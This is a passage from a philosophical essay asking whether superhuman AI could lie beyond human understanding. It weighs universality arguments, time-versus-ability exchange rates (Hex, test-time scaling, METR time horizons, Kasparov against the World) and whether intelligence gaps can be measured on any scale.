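Donald Davidson raised a more radical doubt in his 1974 essay *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*. He argued that we have no grounds for saying that a creature speaks a language if we can't translate any of it. To recognise its noises as speech, we would have to work out what it believes, what it wants and what its sentences mean, and by then we would have begun to translate. One of Egan's readers took this to support Egan's position, since it would mean that we could translate any alien that thinks.

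Davidson's argument is strongest against the idea of a mind that is wholly closed to us, but we can defend a horizon without that idea. A nine-year-old can translate nearly everything a physicist says at breakfast, and has every reason to regard her as a thinker, but can't follow her lecture an hour later. Nagel, partly in response to Davidson, imagined people whose minds never develop past the age of nine. If they used Davidson's reasoning to conclude that nothing lay beyond their language, they would be wrong.

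### Which parts of the objection survive

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the most careful recent statement of universality, and they treat it as a claim that still needs a proof. They study how people might come to understand neural networks, and they use "alien concepts" to mean concepts that a machine relies on but nobody could translate into human ones. The strong form of their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence in some suitable class, given enough time, good explanations and memory aids. A weaker form covers only most of what is important. They credit Deutsch with the idea and compare the principle to the universality of Turing machines, which has exact definitions and a proof. But they say plainly that they offer no arguments for their own principle, and they leave it to others to define the class of intelligences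 it covers.

The objection holds for computation. If the Church–Turing thesis holds for everything physical, no superhuman mind will compute anything that a person with unlimited time and paper couldn't. The gap between such a mind and ours would then be unlike the gap between a Turing machine and a finite automaton, because a Turing machine can compute things that a finite automaton can't.

The objection also weakens the dog comparison, even if nobody proves universality, because a single threshold, with dogs below it and humans above, would explain the same facts. Egan's point about unfamiliar ideas adds some support, since people have so far managed to teach one another even the strangest parts of physics. But humans came up with all of those ideas, so they are a biased sample of the ideas there are.

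Being able to compute something doesn't imply being able to understand it, so we can't conclude that every gap in intelligence is really a gap in speed and memory. Some gaps may be, but then their size matters more than their kind. If people needed ten years to learn what a greater mind worked out in a day, they would be slow students. If they needed ten million years, they would be no better off than the dog, even though they lacked only time.

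## How far thinking time can stand in for ability

### An exchange rate between time and ability

Suppose two thinkers work separately on the same problem. The exchange rate between time and ability is the time the weaker one needs to reach an equally good result, divided by the time the stronger one takes. If the weaker one needs ten years to do what the stronger one does in a day, the rate is about 3,650 to one. We can't tell from a single rate whether the gap is one of speed or of intelligence. We also need to know what happens to the rate as problems get harder.

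If the rate stays constant, the weaker thinker is just slower. If it rises steeply, she can still solve every problem, but the harder ones soon take longer than a lifetime. If there is a ceiling, a level of difficulty she can never get past however long she works, the rate beyond it is infinite. Only a ceiling is an intelligence gap in the strict sense of a difference that extra time wouldn't remove, but a steeply rising rate has much the same effect in practice.

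How far time can stand in for ability depends partly on what a thinker can check, so one weakness can produce any of these patterns. Suppose a problem has n steps, and the stronger thinker gets every step right first time, while the weaker one gets a step right one time in ten. If the weaker thinker can tell at once whether a step is right, she needs about ten tries for each, so the rate is 10 however long the problem is. If she finds out only at the end, she has to get every step right in a single run, which happens about once in 10ⁿ runs. The rate is a million for six steps and a trillion for twelve. If she can't recognise a correct answer even at the end, or if one of the steps would never occur to her, no amount of time is enough.

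### Training against search in Hex

Board-game programs make the exchange rate fairly easy to measure, because researchers can vary a program's skill and its thinking time separately. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board until one connects their own two sides. The networks learned by playing against themselves. On each turn, the network suggests promising moves and a search explores what might follow. Longer training improves the network's judgement, and a larger search gives it more time to think.

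On a 9×9 board, Jones let the programs examine between 1 and 512 positions for each move. He found that a program with ten times the training could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the computation during play. A program with a tenth of its rival's training therefore needs about 15 times as much computation per move to match it, and one with a hundredth needs about 225 times as much. One with a thousandth would need 3,375 times as much, but Jones's largest search was 512 times his smallest, so he could not have tested with any single network whether the pattern continued that far.

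Each network also improved along an S-curve as its search grew, slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all. The curve was regular enough that, according to *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), an equation based on part of one network's results accurately predicted the rest. Play could in principle still improve beyond this plateau, because the game is finite and even an untrained program could search all of it and play perfectly. The board has 81 cells, each empty, black or white, so there are fewer than 10³⁹ possible arrangements. Working through them all at a billion a second might take more than 10²² years.

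Jones had wondered whether a network's play would suddenly improve when it learned some key insight, but it never did. A program with twice its opponent's training won about two games in three. The win rate would be the same if each side drew one random number per unit of computation and the highest number won. This suggests that skill at Hex might amount to having more strategies to choose from, in which case a weaker player could make up the difference by trying more of them. Jones warned that the matching win rates might be a coincidence and that the smooth progress might be specific to Hex.

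Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found a similarly steady relationship between computation and strength in Connect Four and Pentago. They also noted that a smaller network can be better under a time limit, because it takes less computation to run. Even the ranking of two players can therefore depend on how long they have to think. All these games have fixed rules and an agreed winner, so it's unusually easy to tell a good idea from a bad one.

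### Giving language models longer

Language models work on less tidy problems, and researchers have tried several ways of giving them more time to think. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues made a model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. Its score on a difficult school mathematics competition rose from 50% to 57%. The gains levelled off after about six additions, and adding more could send the model into repetitive loops, much as Vinge had expected of a mind with fixed capacity.

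Many fresh attempts can achieve more than one long attempt if there is a way to check them. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown and colleagues let a model try repeatedly to fix real software bugs and used automatic tests to see which attempts worked. It fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%, so a weaker model overtook a stronger one by trying more often. On problems with no automatic check, the researchers chose an answer by a vote among the attempts or by having another model score them. These methods stopped improving after several hundred attempts, even though correct answers kept turning up for more of the problems, which left the model like the weaker thinker who can't recognise a correct answer when she has one.

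Yue and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to training in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared base models with versions that had been given training meant to teach them to reason. The trained versions did better with one attempt at each problem, but with enough attempts, often hundreds, the base models solved at least as many problems. The training had largely changed how often the models reached a right answer rather than which problems they could solve, so a finite number of extra attempts could make up for the lack of it. However, the study counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded, so the base models would still have needed someone to pick out the right answer.

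All three experiments used models that are well out of date, and the point at which gains level off has certainly moved since. I expect the importance of checking has changed less, because however good a model is, a thousand attempts help little if no one can tell which one worked.

### People and AI agents with the same budget

In 2024, the evaluation organisation METR gave human experts and AI agents the same seven problems in AI research engineering. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a code editor.) When both had two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the people. With eight hours, the people were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, they scored twice as high as the best agent. It is hard to say which side was the weaker thinker, because the agents worked faster but the people gained more from extra time.

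METR has since made a similar comparison in money instead of hours. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. METR measured it on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 steps. METR estimated that each 1% improvement took people about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, and that most of this time went into ideas that failed.

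METR then tested whether six AI models could improve on a recent record, spending up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. The highest expenditure horizon was about $3,300, compared with an estimated $250,000 of human work on the whole project. METR didn't test the models released that summer, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now.

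Even for the older models, the result is weak evidence of a ceiling. Each agent worked alone for a limited time, while the volunteers had two years to try out each other's ideas. A single volunteer who started from the same record with $10,000 might also have run out of ideas. The comparison still shows that one thinker can be cheaper than another for small improvements but more expensive for large ones, so no single exchange rate can describe the difference between people and these agents.

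### Human hours as a measure of ability

METR's best-known measure states an AI model's ability in human time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation arrives at the figure. It hires professionals with about five years' experience to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks and looks at how their success rate falls as the human time increases. The curve has roughly the form

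p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time, h is the horizon, and k sets how sharply success falls. When t equals h, p is ½. If k is 1, the chance of success reaches 80% on tasks a quarter as long, so a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours would have an 80% horizon of two.

METR's time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often take it to be how long a model can work by itself. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. The parts of a long task also have to depend on one another. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already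 tried.

The horizons have grown very quickly. They were about an hour in March 2025, and by May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI research depends on were still improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

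METR has to assume, to state ability in human hours, that tasks which take people equally long are about equally hard for an AI. This is true only on average. A GPT-5 agent with a horizon of a little over two hours always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed at another third. METR runs each task six times, so extra attempts did not help on the tasks the agent always failed.

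The scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for an AI depends on the time it takes a person. It found that a task that takes a person 30 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes 2 minutes. A model can therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

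The kind of work matters at least as much as its length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by October its agents were completing 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those taking four to eight. Success varied far more between types of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. The commentator Naam argues from figures like these in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's horizons greatly overstate what AI can do on real work, because a computer can score only fairly neat tasks. METR had already found that its agents did worse on messier tasks. But even if METR's overall horizon is too high, its estimated growth rate could still be right.

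Checking is also a problem for tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks that METR added in November. In one, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Developers train models largely by rewarding successful attempts, which is much harder when nobody can quickly tell whether an attempt succeeded.

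The human completion times are uncertain too. METR (2026) noted in January that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% whatever assumptions it used. The horizons themselves were less reliable, because a systematic error as large as the differences in speed between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

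That reanalysis also looked at people who had tried a task and failed, whom METR leaves out because it averages only successful times. Taking them into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Some of these people would have finished with another day, and others might never have finished, but a failed attempt looks the same in either case, so we can't tell from it whether the person lacked time or ability.

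Time horizons are based on how long tasks take people, so they also can't measure an ability that no amount of human time could match. If nobody could ever complete a task, it would have no length in human hours, and completing it wouldn't add to a model's time horizon. Time horizons can show AI catching up with skilled people and overtaking them, but only on tasks that people can finish.

### Kasparov against the World

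Weaker players can try to make up for a lack of skill with numbers as well as time. In 1996 the former world champion Anatoly Karpov played a chess game over the internet against a crowd that chose its moves by vote, and won easily. Three years later Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player in the world, played a much better organised crowd. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries joined the World Team, which had about a day for each move. Four young experts recommended moves, and the voters argued about them on a bulletin board.

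The World Team's tenth move was a queen move that nobody had tried in a recorded game, and soon afterwards many commentators thought its position was at least as good as Kasparov's. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and wrote that he had never put so much effort into a game.

The difference from 1996 seems to have come more from a way of sorting the voters' ideas than from the number of voters. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old expert who had found the new queen move, kept a record of every suggestion and the best reply to it. Anyone could look for a mistake in it, and much stronger players began to send her their analysis. From the 10th move to the 50th, the voters chose her recommendation every time. Without such a record, a crowd that votes on its moves tends to play at about the level of its typical member, however large it is, because most voters can't tell whose idea is best.

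At most, this game suggests that a group can get close to a much stronger individual if its members can check each other's ideas and some of them are already very good. We can't work out from it how many amateurs it would take to match Kasparov. It was a single game, the World Team had grandmasters and chess programs, and Kasparov had up to twelve hours for each move and occasionally consulted two colleagues.

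### Humanity as the weaker thinker

In the event horizon thesis, the weaker thinker is all of humanity, working for centuries with its libraries and computers. None of these experiments tests such a thinker. Each experiment also had a known standard of success to compare the weaker thinker with, such as perfect play in Hex or a task that skilled people had already finished. To measure humanity's exchange rate between thinking time and ability in the same way, we would need a stronger mind's results on problems we hadn't solved, and then a very long time to try to match them.

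A long period of failure doesn't prove there is a ceiling. Pierre de Fermat stated his last theorem in about 1637, and by 1900 nobody had proved it, although many of Europe's best mathematicians had tried. A plot of their progress would have been flat for more than 260 years. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, using ideas that didn't exist in 1900. A trained Hex network's judgement stays the same however long it searches, but humanity changes while it works on a problem, because people invent new concepts and teach them to the next generation. That may be why humanity's curve can start to rise again after centuries.

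Fermat's Last Theorem gives us a reason not to infer a limit on human ability from a long period without progress, but it doesn't show that humanity has no limit. It is a well-known example because people eventually proved it. If there are problems we could never solve, we would see the same lack of progress on them, and however long we waited, we couldn't tell that it was permanent.

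## Whether an intelligence gap has a size

People who expect a horizon usually describe the intelligence gap behind it as an amount, saying that a superhuman mind would be far more intelligent than we are, or as far above us as we are above dogs. The computer scientist Toby Walsh objected that it isn't clear how to measure intelligence, and *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists this among his reasons for thinking that an intelligence explosion is far from inevitable. If intelligence doesn't come in amounts, no mind can be as far above us as we are above dogs. Premise 3 of the dog argument, that some minds could stand to us as we stand to dogs, would then need another meaning.

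### The line from mouse to Einstein

People who talk about amounts of intelligence usually picture it as a line. Yudkowsky often drew one in his lectures, and in *My Childhood Role Model* he contrasted it with the line most people seem to have in mind, which starts with the village idiot and ends with Einstein. Yudkowsky's line has the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near its left-hand end, with the two people almost touching, and then continues a long way to the right. He put the two people close together because their brains have the same parts and nearly the same design, while the design of a chimpanzee's brain is much further from either. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006, he told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be way off on the right.

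The spacing matters for forecasts. If all humans fit into a tiny stretch of the line, an AI that improves steadily will pass from the least able person to the most able almost at once. But Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, pointed out that chess programs took about four decades to go from beating beginners to beating Kasparov.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander tried to reconcile this record with Yudkowsky's argument, which he had found very convincing, in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). He suggested that human brains may be so badly suited to chess that the worst players play about as badly as anyone could. He compared such players to a girl with a powerful computer that her parents have locked to run only the game Minecraft, so that she has to build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks to do her homework. But driving is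 much closer to what brains evolved for, and self-driving cars had also been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best. So he considered whether the human range really is enormous. On an imaginary "Zoological IQ", a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200.

The nearest real measure Alexander could find was the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with its body size. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. If you divide the scores, the gap between mouse and chimpanzee seems larger, because a chimpanzee's score is five times a mouse's and a human's is only three times a chimpanzee's. Subtracting them makes the gap between chimpanzee and human seem larger, at 5 points compared with 2. He didn't know which comparison to use.

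Yudkowsky has since agreed that he underestimated the distance from the village idiot to Einstein. He added that AI had covered it in about five years, less than 7% of the field's 75-year history. Everyone can measure years of work, but they show how hard engineers found the improvement with the methods and money they had. Two brains can be almost identical in design and still differ hugely in what they achieve, so Yudkowsky and Hofstadter may both have been right, about different things. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* discusses the same distances without adopting a formal unit.

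### What a scale has to provide

Measuring the size of a gap requires a scale that does more than rank things. The Mohs scale of hardness only ranks minerals. Talc is 1, corundum (the mineral in rubies) is 9 and diamond is 10, because each mineral scratches the ones below it. Laboratory tests show diamond to be several times as hard as corundum, so the step from 9 to 10 is larger than all the steps from 1 to 9 together, and the difference between two Mohs numbers doesn't measure the difference in hardness.

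To compare the sizes of gaps, we need a scale with equal steps. Degrees Celsius are equal steps, so we can say that the afternoon warmed up twice as much as the morning did. But 20 °C isn't twice as hot as 10 °C, because 0 °C is only the freezing point of water. To say that one amount is twice another, we also need a zero that means none of the quantity, as it does for length or weight.

Alexander's figures have equal steps and a real zero, but only as a measure of relative brain size. To use them as a measure of intelligence, someone would have to know how much intelligence each extra unit adds and whether that amount is always the same.

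IQ scores only rank people. Test designers give a test to a large sample of people, rank the results, and assign numbers so that the scores form a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A person who does better than about 98% of people gets 130, no matter how many more questions they answered correctly. The steps from 100 to 115 and from 115 to 130 are equal because the designers chose a bell curve, and nobody has shown that they represent equal differences in intelligence.

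A rank also has no meaning above the top of the population. The best of eight billion people would have an IQ of about 195. Alexander mentions the physicist Stephen Hsu's calculation that genetic engineering could eventually produce people a hundred standard deviations above average. As a rank, that would be the best of roughly 10²¹⁷⁴ people, but only about 10¹¹ have ever lived. The hundred standard deviations must therefore be a projection of something else, such as the summed effects of many gene variants, and they don't show what those people could do.

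### Legg and Hutter's single number

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Hutter proposed a measure that doesn't depend on comparing people. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they compared definitions by psychologists and concluded that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

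The agent, π, is a rule that selects the next action based on everything that has happened so far. It could be a program or a person pushing buttons. An environment, μ, is a rule that responds to each action with something to observe and a reward. One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a playground slide. The agent gets a small reward for resting at the bottom, nothing for climbing, and a much larger reward for sliding down, so an agent that looks only one step ahead will rest at the bottom forever.

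V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which Legg and Hutter limit to at most 1. The set E contains every environment that keeps to this limit and whose rules a computer could follow, including rules that involve chance.

K(μ), the environment's complexity, is the length in binary digits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight in the total, and it halves with every extra digit. A 10-digit description gives a weight of about a thousandth, and a 30-digit description gives about a billionth. The agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is the sum of its weighted results.

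Legg and Hutter justified the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. On a test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but it gives 58 next, which nobody considers the intelligent answer. The weights make simple patterns count most, so an agent can't score well if it misses them. Deep Blue scores very low because it is superb in only one environment, a rather complex one, and useless in the rest. A program that just keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards scores higher.

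Υ can't exceed 1, because the weights add up to no more than 1 and no V exceeds 1. No agent can reach 1, because some environments reward opposite choices. In one, choosing the left door brings a reward and choosing the right door ends the game, and in another it's the other way round. The best possible agent is called AIXI. At each step it considers every environment that could have produced its experience so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, works out how each possible course of action would turn out in all of them, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment.

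So intelligence has an upper limit in at least one exact sense. Legg and Hutter didn't know how far below it people are. They thought a person's score might not be very high even compared with some learning programs, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from human senses.

The formula's exactness depends on the choice of programming language, which the formula leaves open and which changes the length of the shortest description. Legg and Hutter noted that changing the language adds at most a fixed number of digits. That hardly matters for a description a million digits long, but in the formula 20 extra digits make an environment's weight a million times smaller. In 2015 Hutter and Jan Leike proved that for any program there is some language in which it scores close to the maximum. Such languages are contrived, and a reasonable person wouldn't pick one, but the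 mathematics doesn't rule them out. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

### Chess, tic-tac-toe and the choice of scale

Even with an agreed measure, the size of a gap can depend on how we scale it. Hutter imagined a world in which the only activity is chess. Suppose perfect play has an ability I of 1, and the best program at time t has ability t. As t approaches 1, the programs approach perfection without any explosion in ability. If we instead measure the same programs by 1/(1 − I), their ranking stays the same, but the best score at time t is 1/(1 − t), which goes to infinity.

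Hutter called this a mathematical singularity that probably involves no real explosion of intelligence. He found the original scale more plausible, because an improvement of 0.001 seems equally tiny wherever it occurs. But the other scale can also measure something real. If I is the share of a program's moves that are perfect, and mistakes occur independently, then 1/(1 − I) is the average number of moves per mistake.

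| Share of perfect moves, I | Moves per mistake, 1/(1 − I) | Chance of 40 perfect moves in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | about 1 in a trillion |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.5% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 67% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 96% |

The first column shows progress slowing to almost nothing, the second shows it growing tenfold at each of the last two steps, and the third shows one large jump between 0.9 and 0.99. Depending on the column, the last program is better than the one before by 0.009, by a factor of ten or by 29 percentage points. A graph that shows intelligence exploding is therefore weak evidence until we know why its author chose that vertical axis.

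A small difference on a scale can still be important. Hutter suggested that among nearly perfect competitors, a tiny advantage might decide which one survives, as a fraction of a second can decide a race.

In some worlds, nobody could have an advantage over us. Hutter's example is tic-tac-toe, where a player who knows the right replies never loses. People can learn these replies in an afternoon, so even the most intelligent possible mind could only draw against a careful ten-year-old who knew them. Chance can also limit the advantage. In a guessing game that Legg and Hutter describe, the player predicts how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always one, which is right half the time, so a superintelligence could do no better than we can.

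Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to follow every line of play to the end of the game. This sets a limit on skill, but the strategy takes far too much computation to use, so there is plenty of room for improvement below that limit. Hutter thought the real world is much richer than chess, perhaps without any limit. But some parts of it are more like tic-tac-toe or the coins, so the room above human performance must differ greatly between tasks.

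### Intelligence as many abilities

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, thinks it is a mistake to rank intelligence along a single line. In his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, he asked how anyone could rank animals as different as a squirrel, a parrot, an octopus and a blue whale by intelligence. Scientists have many measures of particular kinds of thinking but no single measure that covers them all. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which a person could not do. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept, and that AIs will be different from us rather than above us.

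He also argued that a mind built to do everything will always do worse than specialised ones, just as no single machine beats an ordinary person at every physical task, although machines as a group do. The evidence since then is mostly against him on this point. Thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5.2, a general model from November 2026. In a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, it outperformed most of the AI systems built specifically to control robots.

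In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), the psychologist Steven Pinker reached a conclusion like Kelly's by defining intelligence as using information to attain a goal in an environment. The same basketball strategy is intelligent if a team wants to win and stupid if it wants to lose, so he held that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He predicted "better and better gadgets" but no superintelligence.

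Aaronson admitted that he had no definition of superintelligence, so he gave an example. An AI that said whatever Einstein would have said, a thousand times faster, would discover special relativity within hours of learning what Einstein knew in 1904. Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein", citing Einstein's belief that only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself. He also doubted that speed would help much with science. If each added component of a theory multiplies the number of candidates by ten, a searcher a thousand times faster can handle only three more. Aaronson answered that a simulated Einstein would also have Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts through the candidates.

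Aaronson's example shows that a machine could be formidable even if nobody can measure intelligence. But it's an example of weak superhumanity, so it doesn't show that a gap in intelligence makes sense. His later example, in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, is closer to what the event horizon thesis needs. He imagined a mind that exceeded the mathematician John von Neumann in understanding and insight as much as von Neumann exceeded an average person. Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's powers, which anyone can list and would recognise, and argued that no single physiology provides flight, X-ray vision and cold breath together. Aaronson replied that a sceptic in the nineteenth century could have said the same about a device that plays music, keeps a calendar and does difficult calculations. Engineers later built that device because one mechanism could do all three.

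Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) that intelligence can't be reduced to one number. They define it almost as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Getting a number would require dividing all possible tasks into types, deciding how much each type matters, and combining the results. One reasonable way of doing this might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while an equally reasonable one might give it a very different number. Giving more weight to the tasks people care about would only measure how closely a system resembles humans. Humans themselves do badly in deep water and interstellar space, and they can't sense electric fields or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads and then recite them.

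Chilson and Schwitzgebel call a mind familiar if it thinks and acts as we do, and strange if its strengths and weaknesses form a pattern we aren't used to. A strange intelligence may fail at something any child can do and still be extremely capable. They discuss image classifiers, programs that label pictures, which can mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle after changes to the image that no person would notice. If intelligence were measured on a single line, such a mistake would place the program far below us. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare it to an optical illusion, which fools people without showing that they are stupid. They expect AI to remain strange, and think people will keep some advantages as long as our brains and AI's design differ.

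Current models fit the description fairly well. Thezvi reports that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", meaning that its abilities are general but uneven. The prediction that people will always keep some advantages is less certain. A difference in design makes it likely that the advantages won't all disappear together, but it doesn't make any particular one likely to last.

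### What 14 points on the Epoch index mean

If abilities were wholly unrelated, no single number could summarise them usefully. For AI models, one number does surprisingly well. The research group Epoch AI builds its Epoch Capabilities Index from 41 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. A benchmark usually stops being informative within one to three years, because the best models get nearly everything right, so the index links old and new benchmarks through the models that have taken both. It treats each model as having a single ability, C, and each benchmark as having a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a. The expected score then has the form

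1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score one half. Epoch AI finds the values that best fit all the results together.

The test results can't determine a zero or a unit for the scale, because the predicted scores stay the same if we add 100 to every C and D, or if we double every C and D and halve every a. Epoch AI therefore fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, a score of 150. In November 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which is 16% higher than GPT-5's score. If Epoch AI had given the two reference models 0 and 100 instead, the same test results would have given Fable 5.2 a score of 220, more than twice GPT-5's. Neither ratio measures how much more capable Fable 5.2 is, because both depend on the reference scores Epoch AI chose.

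Differences between scores are more informative. The best score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models trained to reason at length appeared. Epoch AI found a rise of only 6 points a year among models without that training. Fourteen points is also 70% of the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. When the index was launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, so at that rate a gain of 14 points would mean succeeding at tasks about seven times as long. Small differences are less reliable because the scores are uncertain. The 90% range for o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, is 133 to 138.

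According to Epoch AI, a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But these steps are equal because of the formula, not the results alone. If we write x for e^C and y for e^D, the expected score becomes xᵃ / (xᵃ + yᵃ). This formula predicts the same result on every benchmark, but each 14-point rise multiplies x by the same factor, so the steady progress since 2024 becomes exponential growth. As with Hutter's chess programs, the facts fit both descriptions.

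The same difference in index points can also mean different gains on different tests. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 nano, with an index score of about 139, solved 8% of the problems on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, while a version of GPT-5 mini that scored 3 points higher on the index solved 19%. That version of GPT-5 mini got 78% on an easier benchmark that imitates a school competition, where a few more points would soon have left it little room to improve. A model can also be better at mathematics than its overall score suggests, and a highly specialised one can get a low score despite excelling in its own field.

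The benchmarks may also measure the wrong thing. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* argues that designers often build them without formally checking that they measure the right thing, and that average accuracy reveals little about why a model succeeds or how far its abilities extend. Developers can also train models for the tests. People are hard to place on the same scale, because some tests that nearly everyone finds trivial are hard for AI models, and some that people find hard are easy for models. A 14-point lead is good evidence that one model will do better than another on most tests of the usual kind, but the index doesn't measure whether the weaker model could catch up with more time or follow the stronger one's explanations.

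### Comparing minds without a scale

One mind can be better than another without being better by any particular amount. If it does at least as well on every task and better on some, it ranks higher however we weight the tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's Model X and Model Y would still give different scores, but they would rank the two minds in the same order. So "smarter than humans" has a clear meaning in that case, even if Kelly is right that there are many kinds of thinking.

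Such a complete lead would be very unlikely if abilities were independent. If a mind had a 90% chance of being ahead in each of a hundred unrelated abilities, its chance of being ahead in all of them would be about 1 in 38,000. Correlations between abilities make a complete lead much more likely. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, and psychologists call what the results have in common *g*, for general intelligence. The writer Sarah Constantin asked Pinker, who accepts that *g* is real, why it shouldn't continue beyond the human range.

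Pinker answered that *g* summarises differences among humans and doesn't explain how thinking works. Better swimmers may also be better fencers on average, he wrote, but nobody can design a superathlete by extending the overall score in the pentathlon. Computers have beaten people at parts of IQ tests since the 1970s without gaining the abilities that go with high scores in people. He is right that a correlation in one population needn't hold in another, but AI models' results on different benchmarks are correlated too. That correlation may disappear if designers find new ways to build models, but for now AI tends to improve in many areas at once.

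Yudkowsky also defined intelligence without IQ, as optimisation power divided by the resources used. Optimisation power measures how small a target a mind hits. Finding the one combination in 1,000 that opens a lock takes about 10 bits of it, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A burglar who tries 500 combinations and one who works out the right one after five tries both achieve about 10 bits, but the second needs a hundredth of the tries. This measure has equal steps and a real zero, but it covers only one goal at a time. Nobody knows how many bits of lock-picking are worth a bit of medicine, so a total for all goals needs weights again. Somebody also has to decide whether to count time, energy or money as the resource.

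The critics are therefore right that nobody can yet say how large the gap between us and a superintelligence would be. This is a serious problem for forecasts in which intelligence doubles or grows by 10% per generation, but much less of one for the event horizon thesis, which doesn't need to give the gap a size. We can describe an intelligence gap by naming the things that the lesser mind can't work out, however long it has.

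A mind could be beyond our understanding without being better than us at everything. A dog can follow a scent trail that its owner can't detect, but it doesn't understand why it is going to the vet. Similarly, an AI could be worse than a six-year-old at folding towels and still make plans that none of us could follow.

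## What people have been able to follow of superhuman results

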